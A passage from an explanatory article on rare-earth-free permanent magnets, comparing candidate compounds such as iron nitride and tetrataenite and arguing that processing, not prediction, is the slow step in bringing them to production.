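| Tetrataenite (iron–nickel) | No | Known from meteorites; researchers reported a fast way to make it in 2022 |

Sm₂Fe₁₇N₃ is the clearest counterexample, because researchers made it by adding nitrogen to a known compound, and manufacturers sell magnets made from it. Iron nitride also counts if pilot production is enough. Tetrataenite doesn't count yet because, according to McKenzie, nobody knows what coercivity it could reach.

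No magnet discovered since 1982 has displaced neodymium magnets, and none of those without rare earths has reached mass production. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, only two rare-earth-free permanent magnets were in large-scale production in 2023, ferrite and alnico (an alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt). Both are decades older than neodymium magnets. The article also cites a 2019 estimate that more than 90% of the magnets in car drive motors were neodymium magnets.

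In the 1980s, manufacturers sold a rare-earth-free magnet made of manganese, aluminium and carbon, but they abandoned it as neodymium magnets took over. Researchers are now trying again with related alloys. *Recent Advancements in Bulk Processing of Rare-Earth-Free Hard Magnetic Materials* (Scheiber and Bachmaier, 2026) reviews ways to make solid magnets from manganese–aluminium, manganese–bismuth, iron–nickel, iron nitride and other materials. Most of these compounds have been known for decades, and the remaining work is largely in processing them.

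### Proposing compounds or making them?

Researchers who build prediction tools usually say that choosing what to make is the slow step. Yaroslav Mudryk, who led the 2023 work at Ames, says that discovery has traditionally depended on slow, expensive experiments. Potier makes the same case for NEMAD, saying that laboratories can't test every possible combination of elements.

McKenzie, who is closer to manufacturing, thinks the hard part is improving a material and its production process, which "can literally take decades". Masato Sagawa, who invented neodymium magnets, told a conference in 2023 that bringing them to about 90% of their theoretical maximum energy product had taken 40 years.

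Iron nitride supports this second view. Its composition and high magnetisation were already known, yet Niron dates the invention of a stable magnet to 2011 and doesn't expect large-scale production until 2027. A better prediction of its Curie temperature would not have made its development any faster.

Neodymium magnets are a partial counterexample, because they went on sale within a few years of their discovery and were improved over 40 years while already in use. An exceptionally good compound can therefore reach the market sooner, which is a reason to keep searching, provided the search also selects for anisotropy.

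Novomag's iron-based compounds, the candidates from the iron–cobalt–zirconium search and NEMAD's list add up to more than 400 proposed materials. A laboratory that made and measured one a month would need about 35 years to test them all, not counting the time needed to turn any of them into a working magnet.

Few laboratories are equipped to do this. J. Ping Liu, a magnet researcher at the University of Texas at Arlington, told UT Arlington (2025) that most American university groups in the field had closed or moved to other subjects for lack of money. The Houston and Iowa grants will pay for some of the missing laboratory work. They total $5.6 million, about 0.3% of the planned cost of Niron's Alabama factory.
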